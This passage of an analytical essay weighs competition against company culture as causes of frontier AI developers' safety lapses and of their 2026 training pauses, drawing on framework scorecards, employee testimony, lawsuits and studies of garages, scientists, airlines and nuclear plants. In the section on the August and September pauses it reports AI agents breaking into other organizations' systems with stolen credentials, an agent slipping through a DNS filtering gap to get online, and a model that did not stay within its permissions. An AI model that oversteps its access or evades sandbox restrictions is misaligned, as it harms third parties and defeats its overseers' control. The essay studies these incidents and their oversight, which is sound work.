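
The race to launch explains why a company would shorten a test better than it explains why a company would silence a critic, because silencing a critic doesn't finish a model any sooner. But some of the incidents are disputed, and a company may also fear that a critic could damage its reputation with customers or investors.

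### What each company puts in writing

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which still contained the promise to pause that the company later dropped.

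A framework that combined the best existing passage from any company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in risk governance (who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks them afterwards), where the combined framework would score 75% and the median is 20%. Only Anthropic documents an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve frameworks contain nothing on internal audit.

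Of all the scores, those for governance may be the best evidence for the dispositional explanation. Appointing a risk officer or protecting employees who report violations takes much less time than another month of testing, so a company could do either even in a close race. Anthropic, which competes at the frontier and depends on investors, scored 49% for governance. Google DeepMind, whose parent pays for its work from profits, scored 12%. Neither competitive pressure nor funding pressure readily explains that difference.

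Size and legal caution might explain why companies' frameworks score differently. Google may have strong internal controls that it doesn't describe in its framework, and a company with more to lose in court has more reason to avoid detailed promises. California's SB 53 has made precise wording riskier. Some small companies have less to lose. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the leading five, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may promise more because they face less pressure to keep their promises. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, got the third-highest overall score, and SaferAI had helped it write its framework.

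A company's statements about its culture are an even poorer guide to how it behaves. xAI scored 50% for risk culture, partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments, while eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. xAI also scored 75% for letting staff speak up. Yet it released Grok 4 without a safety report and came near the bottom of the 2026 index. Stelling and colleagues warn that they took the documents at face value and couldn't check whether companies follow them.

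### Pressure differs between companies

All these comparisons treat the companies as if they were in the same situation, which is only roughly true. A leader can lose its position by waiting, but a company that is already behind may have little chance of catching up unless it hurries. In the race experiment described earlier, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies that failed the July 2026 index, have mostly trailed the leaders. Their grades could reflect weak cultures or the effects of being behind with fewer staff and less money.

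Meta's record makes this reply less convincing. Meta had also fallen behind, but its score rose in every edition, while xAI's fell in the last two. So being behind doesn't determine what a company does, although Meta has far more money than xAI from its other businesses, which may help explain the difference.

Either explanation could also account for Anthropic's lead. Anthropic sells largely to businesses, which may pay for reliability, and many of its employees joined because of its reputation for safety. It would therefore lose more by appearing careless than a company whose customers and staff cared less, so market pressure might explain its good grades. But Anthropic chose to sell to businesses and built that reputation itself, and its founders' priorities probably influenced both.

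The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, and its reviewers don't regard culture as the whole explanation either. In 2024 the reviewers concluded that, without independent oversight, companies couldn't resist profit-driven incentives to cut corners. In 2025 the institute said that it published the index partly to improve those incentives, because competition can encourage a race to the bottom. Both statements fit the view that all the companies face pressure to cut corners but differ in how far they resist it.

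### What departing employees have said

Employees can see things that scorecards don't record, such as whether managers give a safety team the computing power it asks for. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the company's Superalignment team until both left in May 2024. In posts on X on 17 May, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed in a reply that the company had much more to do.

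Leike's statement is strong testimony for the dispositional explanation. He knew firsthand what his team had received, described a decline over years rather than one hurried launch, and blamed the company's priorities without mentioning a rival. But "shiny products" are what OpenAI sells in competition with other companies. He observed that managers put products ahead of safety, which is evidence of a poor safety climate. He was less able to judge from inside OpenAI whether managers elsewhere would have done the same under equal pressure.

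Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left the previous month because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. That makes his criticism more credible, since it is hard to see what he stood to gain. After Vox reported on these agreements in May 2024, OpenAI stopped enforcing them. Altman apologized and said he hadn't known the company was threatening to take back shares that former employees had already earned.

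Protest resignations tend to make a company look worse than its average employee thinks it is. Employees who think the company is careful usually stay, and those who leave for ordinary reasons rarely publish a statement. Some people who resign in protest also join a competitor, as Leike did when he moved to Anthropic within weeks.

Exit agreements bias the evidence the other way. Suppose 40 of 100 safety researchers at one company distrust its managers, compared with 10 of 100 at another. If exit agreements leave only four people in each group free to speak, an observer who counted public critics would think the two cultures equally good. The number of protest resignations is therefore a poor measure of culture. What departing employees say, and how they know it, is more useful evidence.

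Many of the employees who have criticized AI developers describe a problem that extends beyond their own employer. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter warning that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. When Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, left that October, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready. Steven Adler argued in January 2025 that even a developer that wants to be responsible faces rivals that can cut corners to catch up, and that this pushes all of them to speed up.

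Even Anthropic has had such a resignation. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research there, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before the company dropped its promise to pause. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't say that Anthropic had broken a particular promise. But if someone at the company with the highest grades describes such pressure, the cause is unlikely to be unique to OpenAI.

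Testimony of this kind often supports both explanations. An employee who says that competition wore down the culture is saying that competition affects the company's conduct through its culture. But the changed culture may persist after the pressure eases, especially if the people who objected have left. Leike's move shows how such departures could widen the differences between companies, because OpenAI lost a manager who argued for safety research and a competitor gained him.

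### Evidence from the courts

Lawsuits can produce better evidence than resignation statements because witnesses testify under oath and companies have to hand over documents. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025 about a 52-page memo he had written for the company's independent directors, who dismissed Altman in November 2023. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He testified that much of his material came from Mira Murati and that he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people they concerned.

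If the accusations are true, they describe a trait of OpenAI's management that a rival's launch doesn't explain. Managers who mislead colleagues can weaken any safety process that relies on accurate information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

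OpenAI gave a different account in March 2024, after an outside law firm reviewed the dismissal. It said the directors had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Both accounts could be true if the directors had lost trust in Altman for many reasons and safety was a minor one. In that case the memo is good evidence of conflict among the company's leaders, but only indirect evidence about why OpenAI later broke commitments to the public.

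Lawsuits by users concern the products more directly. The Future of Life Institute notes that Adam Raine's family, in its lawsuit over his death, alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. If the allegation is true, the gradual removal would be harder to blame on one rival's event than the shortened GPT-4o tests, but it could still reflect steady competition for users.

### Lapses with no rival launch in view

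The best-known case is OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The company had four years to deliver it. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI was expanding quickly. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power, used that many in the first year, and then doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 units in four years. The promised 20 units would be 1.3% of that total.

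Fortune's sources said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. On Kelley's test, breaking a promise that a company could keep with little sacrifice is evidence of a weak culture, and OpenAI had no launch date to use as an excuse. OpenAI published no schedule for keeping the promise, so it could technically have delivered most of the computing power near the end of the period, but disbanding the team after ten months made that much less likely. It said that other research groups would continue the work, but it seems never to have published how much computing power they received.

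The promise was harder to keep in the first year than over the whole four. Chips were scarce after the success of ChatGPT, and any chip the team used couldn't serve customers or help train the next model. Competition therefore affected how OpenAI allocated its chips every day, whether or not a rival was about to launch. Kelley's consensus comparison doesn't help much here. No other leading developer seems to have promised a safety team a fixed share of its computing power, so we can't tell whether another company would have kept the promise.

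The cases of bypassed review are older. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint safety board to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Kokotajlo described the episode to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied it, then confirmed that the joint board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand. In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors that winter that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

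Hagey also reports that Altman later told Murati the company's lawyers had said a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the joint board's review. OpenAI's top lawyer told her he didn't know where Altman had got that impression. These episodes don't count as lapses, because the board was an internal arrangement and OpenAI had made no public promise about it. They are still relevant to culture, because the earliest happened before any rival had a model to match GPT-4. One objection is that Microsoft was trying to take search users from Google, so the Indian test had a competitive purpose even without a comparable rival model.

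xAI offers a more recent example. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and the final framework of August no longer contained them. xAI also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them fuller versions of its publications. The draft may never have bound the company, and no document shows why it made the changes. But the nearest event was the release of its own model, and a developer with no close rivals would also have found those thresholds inconvenient.

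### Several companies moved in the same direction

The greatest difficulty for the dispositional explanation is that so many developers relaxed their rules at about the same time. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, xAI published its softer framework in August, Google DeepMind weakened its own in September, and Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026. Unchanged company cultures couldn't explain these shifts, and if all four cultures changed within the same eleven months, something outside the companies probably changed them.

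Competition could be that outside cause, and so could imitation or the other influences discussed earlier. Any of these could lead both a careful developer and a careless one to relax their rules, even if the careful one remained stricter. That would fit the index, where Anthropic's score was 2.67 shortly before it dropped its promise and 2.66 a few months after. Standards could therefore fall across the industry without changing the ranking, particularly when reviewers give credit for new documents as companies withdraw old promises.

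The companies differed in how they explained their changes. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several of the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three councils that oversaw its framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function" and made some of its danger thresholds less precise. Anthropic published extensive reasons for its more drastic change. A company can write down its reasons in a few days without delaying a model, so competition is a poor explanation for leaving them out.

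## Why did developers pause in 2026 while competition was strong?

Competition doesn't always decide what developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most important work in the second half of 2026, even though neither was far ahead of the other and both were heading for stock market listings.

| When | What the company stopped | Incident beforehand? | Rival release during or soon after | Did an existing commitment require it? |
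|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of training on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Yes | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | Partly |
| August | Anthropic: some training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Yes | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Apparently not |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Arguably |
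| 28 September | OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Claude Fable 5.2, November | Probably |
| November to January | Anthropic: first training stage of its next model, for at least six weeks | No, according to Anthropic | Too early to tell | Apparently not |

### The August pauses

The pauses began after AI models broke into other organizations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI had attacked Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the platform's servers. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organizations. Meta and Google disclosed similar break-ins by their models in August and September.

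On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the attack and Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security rules caused significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by 20%.

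Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the Astra slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. Strictly, the framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI had said only that Astra might have reached it. The company therefore chose a cautious reading of its framework, six months after critics accused it of reading the framework too narrowly in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework didn't clearly require it to pause training on any other model.

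Anthropic at first said it had no need to pause as OpenAI had, arguing that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, it disclosed a pause of its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents. Anthropic wrote in its 31 August post that the pause covered only its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, so its two statements don't strictly conflict. But the dates suggest that its pause was already under way when it said it didn't need one.

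Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Its product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. No published commitment seems to have required any of this. Anthropic's original promises would apply again if it had a substantial lead, a condition that Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* also notes, but it was probably too close to OpenAI to have one.

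### The September halt and the shelved model

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify a blog post's author. It wasn't supposed to have live internet access, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address directory, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model couldn't get online. OpenAI stopped the run and permanently abandoned that model, although the training had already penalized the behaviour. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system with further attacks.

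The halt lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which cited a later OpenAI post. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, so the halt began on or very near the day of the incident. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Reuters reported, while OpenAI's best models were idle.

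By then OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, so the rule on safeguards during development applied, and the incident had shown that one safeguard didn't work. It is less clear whether that required the company to stop everything while it made repairs.

OpenAI had also failed to follow one of its newest rules. In August it said it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false positive. In September a run's automatic stop failed. Staff were confused about whether the run should have ended, and they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Confusion explains this better than competition or indifference does, since the company later stopped far more than that run.

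News broke on 28 September, during the halt, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that didn't reliably stay within its permissions. The framework's rule on deploying High-capability models probably applied to a successor to Astra, though OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are sufficient. On 18 November OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back to meet its safety standards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that month, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, judged it the best choice for the hardest tasks.

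### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work hadn't progressed enough by January.

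Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei denied the decision was prompted by any incident or any credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and that Amodei called the delays costly.

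The six weeks somewhat overstate Anthropic's loss. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that the company continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for part of the delay. Still, six weeks is most of the seven-week median lead on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's 11 days are about a fifth of that lead.

### Incidents made it more expensive to carry on

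An incident gives a company new reasons to pause. If its agents break into a second organization, it may face lawsuits, lose customers and have trouble claiming that the first break-in was a surprise. In the two-firm example, a firm benefits from breaking its promise only if the resulting losses are below 30, so raising the reputational loss from 15 to 35 would make even a firm with no safety culture keep its promise.

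The timing of OpenAI's decisions fits this explanation well. The company paused reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face attack and stopped its most capable models almost as soon as one of them got online. Its conditions for restarting were also tied to the particular failure. OpenAI waited until it had closed the gap and tested the repair, but not for a rival to stop or a law to pass.

OpenAI's missing risk tiers also fit. The company released GPT-6 Astra without them in early September, between its two training pauses. Publishing the tiers would have taken little effort, so if OpenAI only avoided whatever would set it back most in the race, it should have published them and kept training. A uniformly careful company would have published them and paused. Instead, OpenAI was strict about a danger that had just embarrassed it in public but lax about a document that few people were waiting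 for. It may also have had a legal reason to leave the tiers out, so this comparison isn't decisive.

Google's case suggests that publicity matters as much as the incident. KTVU reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired. Google doesn't seem to have announced any training pause in those four months. Google might have been less careful than OpenAI, or it might have faced less pressure to act because outsiders didn't know about the break-ins. Meta is harder to classify. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies in August, but in September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

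Anthropic's November delay fits less easily, because Amodei says no incident caused it. But he was ruling out a new incident, and earlier ones may still have influenced him. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already called for slower progress, partly because AI had advanced so quickly since the summer. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the essay used the Hugging Face attack as an example of companies not fully controlling their systems.

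### Investigations and expected laws

The companies also had reason to worry about governments. Axios reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and antitrust law, had begun investigating leading AI developers before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Even if the companies knew about the investigation, it was probably not enough on its own to make them pause, because none seems to have paused until the break-ins became known.

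Congress was considering several bills. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes a Senate proposal that would require safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing. OpenAI was open to that proposal and supported a separate one in the House. A company that expects compulsory testing has less to gain by putting off testing. But President Trump had rejected a slowdown, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September was voluntary. The prospect of strict federal rules was therefore too uncertain to explain much by itself, and it hardly explains why OpenAI stopped its models so soon after the September incident.

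Expected laws better explain Anthropic's delay. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay as his proposals for legislation, and he presented the company's voluntary actions as first steps toward following the framework he proposed. A company that asks Congress to restrict everyone is more persuasive if it has already restricted itself. If Congress agreed, Anthropic's rivals would have to accept similar delays, and Anthropic would have lost only a few weeks by going first.

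### Did other companies' pauses make it cheaper to stop?

A company loses less by pausing if its rivals have paused too. The public record gives little support for the idea that OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated their August pauses, though the pauses probably overlapped. By September, the two companies and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. Anthropic denied in August that it needed a pause like OpenAI's. The talks appear to have concerned safety cooperation more than a joint halt, and OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether coordinating an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*.

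OpenAI says that it acted without such assurance. In a statement of 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, it said it had paused in September "at a real competitive cost". It added that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the pause as a sacrifice, and it did not quantify the loss. But Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 during the 11-day pause, so some competitive loss is plausible.

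The statement proposes shared standards so that careful developers don't fall behind careless ones. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and would face changing limits on how far AI could surpass people. OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own results.

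Shared measurements could help because, as Fudenberg and Koh argue, companies can sustain restraint more easily when they can see each other's progress. But perplexity may not be a good enough measure. The Greek site Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

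Delaying was less risky for Anthropic because, when it announced its delay, OpenAI had already halted training twice and was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. But Anthropic still had a reason to hurry, since a rival's pause can also be an opportunity to get ahead.

### Caution may have become valuable

Alberto took Amodei's September essay at face value but said some readers saw it as marketing before Anthropic's flotation. The November delay is harder to explain that way, because Anthropic announced it after selling its shares on 19 November and raising $81 billion. The company still had a share price to protect, though, and it may have wanted to reassure customers and recruits.

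Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors therefore don't seem to have treated a six-week delay as a serious loss, although a simple theory of funding pressure would predict that they would. But this was one day's trading in a company that had been listed for 11 days, and the price could have risen for other reasons. The company's value had already fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to what Scripps News put at around $1.3 trillion. Even if investors rewarded the delay, Anthropic couldn't have been sure beforehand that they would.

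OpenAI had less reputation to gain from its pauses, because explaining them meant reminding people what had gone wrong. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may be an exception, since business customers are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its permissions.

The companies may also have given up less than they appeared to. Diário de Notícias' *CEO da OpenAI junta-se ao apelo de Amodei* points out that the calls to slow down came when OpenAI faced electricity shortages and high costs, and Anthropic was short of computing capacity. A company that can't get enough chips loses less by postponing a large training run, and can use the freed capacity to serve customers. This could have made Anthropic's delay easier. It doesn't explain the timing of OpenAI's September halt, which began with an incident and ended 11 days later, because an electricity shortage would not have started and ended on those dates.

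### What is left for culture to explain

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that culture contributed to the pauses. The company accepted the longest of the training delays even though there had been no new incident and no binding promise or law required it. OpenAI's conduct is also some evidence, especially its cautious reading of the Critical rule and its decision to abandon a model whose training had already penalized the bad behaviour. A company that wanted to do the minimum would probably have tried to keep that model.

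But OpenAI's culture probably changed too little between June and August to explain the change in its conduct. The break-ins are the obvious cause, though culture may have affected how far the company went in response. An incident can also give more influence to people inside a company who already wanted to slow down, so culture and circumstances may both have contributed.

The companies' caution also had limits. They had promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, but Mowshowitz writes that they haven't fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. A commercial interest therefore weakened a safety promise during the same months that the companies were accepting costly delays. Amodei also still rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

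Developers sometimes pause despite pressure from rivals. OpenAI kept its most capable models idle while its closest competitor launched a new one, and Anthropic voluntarily delayed its next model. We can't conclude that culture was the reason, because public incidents, possible legislation, rivals' pauses and the value of a careful reputation all made stopping more attractive than it had been a few months earlier. The training delays were also too short for either company to lose its place at the frontier. Anthropic will face a harder choice if its safety work is unfinished in January and a rival has just released a much better model.

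## What has been found in industries with longer records?

Only a few companies build frontier AI, and they have too few recorded lapses to show whether competition makes lapses more likely. In older industries, economists have compared thousands of garages and factories, and decades of airline accidents, using outcomes that the companies didn't define. Accident investigators there have questioned witnesses and read internal documents that outsiders rarely see.

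### Garages that test their customers' cars

In New York State, private garages test cars for excess emissions. The state fixes the price of a test, but a garage can still attract drivers by passing their cars. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. It compared stations with more or fewer rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for the neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. On average, 7% of cars failed. Each additional rival was associated with a failure rate about 0.09 percentage points lower, or about one fewer failure in every 80.

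Stations close together might pass more cars for innocent reasons, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. Stations can cheat by erasing the fault codes stored in a car's computer. This was easier with cars from before the 2001 model year, because the rules let them pass with two of the computer's self-checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one. Each additional rival was associated with an increase of about 0.25 points in the pass rate of older cars and almost no change for newer ones. The effect also disappeared for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

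Some stations test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. These stations didn't pass more cars where other stations were nearby, and the estimates imply that they passed fewer. Competition doesn't explain that decrease, so areas with more stations probably differ in some other way too. Bennett and colleagues accept that their results don't prove causation. Garages choose where to open, and their reasons could be related to how strictly they test.

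New stations responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. About three-quarters of the new stations closed within two years, so they had more reason to fear losing a customer. Similarly, in the race experiment described earlier, people who were behind took more risks.

The results also suggest that competition wasn't the main cause of cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies of tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that testers fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. An extra rival adds little by comparison. Garages depend on repair work from the people whose cars they test, so they would have some reason to be lenient even without a nearby rival.

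### Scientists racing to publish

When AI developers launch models, they compete more like scientists, who often race to be first, than like emissions stations, which compete for customers. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They deposit their results in a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the data can resolve.

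Hill and Stein used facts that scientists knew before they started, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to estimate how much attention each structure was likely to receive. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of expected attention with those at the 10th. The structures at the 90th percentile were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished these structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

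Promising proteins might be harder to work on, but adjusting for complexity made little difference to the results. Hill and Stein also compared university and company scientists with federally funded groups whose task is to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they have less reason to race. Quality fell less in the federal groups, whereas it should have fallen just as much if promising proteins were only harder. The federal groups may also have different habits and values, however, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of pressure from the effect of culture.

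In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked scientists from several fields about projects and randomly varied how competitive the projects appeared to be. Scientists who believed that a project was very competitive reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks. Because of the random assignment, differences in character between the scientists can't explain the result, but what they report in a survey may differ from what they do in the laboratory.

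Losing a race set teams back but was rarely disastrous. A separate paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that teams whose rivals published first received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. Scientists therefore seem to cut corners even when finishing second still earns substantial credit. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, at a typical cost of $120,000 per structure. An AI developer can also repeat a hurried test after launch, but it can't undo any harm the model has already done.

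### Shortage of money and the rush to produce

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

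The link between higher profits and safer flights became stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years. Lasting differences in how well airlines are managed therefore can't explain the link, though a change of managers that affected both profits and safety still could.

Accidents were rare, at just over one per airline per year, so the estimates are imprecise. Rose's basic result is slightly short of statistical significance by the usual standard. She found no clear link among the largest airlines, perhaps because federal inspectors watched these airlines more closely or because they could borrow more easily. Accident risk also did not rise after 1978, when Congress deregulated fares and routes and so exposed airlines to much more competition.

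Cohn and Wardlaw looked for the same effect across American industry in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). They matched government injury records from 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. Injuries were related to earlier debt but not to later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the borrowing.

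Debt isn't random, so they also studied three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons that had little to do with safety:

- In 2004 Congress temporarily cut the tax on foreign profits that companies brought home, which gave a windfall to those that had such profits.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit became scarce, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at that time.
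- Changes in the oil price during the 2000s gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

Together, the results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by about 8% to 12%. Each event has weaknesses as evidence. The oil comparison, for example, depends on workplaces owned by only 19 companies. But any other explanation would have to fit all three events, which affected largely different companies. Pressure from lenders also seems to worsen safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety declined after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control, and attributed this to the cost-cutting that creditors impose.

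An older study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt committed *fewer* safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small, and that a company can save money in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule an inspector would check. Similarly, an AI developer could keep its commitments and still become less safe if it spent less on safety work it never promised to do.

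A company can also be dangerous when it has plenty of money. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines as world prices changed. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules rose substantially, because a mine that stopped work for safety gave up more valuable output. Injuries fell when mines got more cash without their output becoming more valuable. Both a lack of cash and pressure to keep producing therefore made mines less safe, but the pressure to produce mattered more during a boom. A large funding round might likewise not make an AI developer more careful if the same boom increased what it would lose by waiting.

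Safety does not always get worse as finances do. Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Caskey and Ozel found a similar pattern in workplace injuries, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog. Companies that barely met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than those that beat them comfortably or missed them completely.

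One explanation is that small cuts to training or maintenance are enough to reach a target only when a manager is already close to it. If so, funding pressure may be most dangerous when a company is close to a milestone, such as a revenue target before a share sale. A measure based only on months of cash left would not detect this increase in risk.

### Nuclear plants after deregulation

Competition doesn't always make companies less careful. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that had to compete on price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. This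 method, difference-in-differences, controls for lasting differences between plants and for trends that affected all of them.

Safety improved at the plants that were sold. They had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman calls her estimates noisy because such events are rare, but she got similar results with several methods. The plants also generated about 10 percentage points more electricity after the sales, which one might expect to cause more accidents.

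Hausman thinks the reason is that a running nuclear plant was very profitable in a competitive market, and a safety problem could shut it down for months. Under price regulation, a utility could recover its costs from customers, so it lost less from a shutdown. Competition therefore increased the penalty for carelessness. In the two-firm example, this would be like making the penalty for breaking a promise larger than the gain from breaking it.

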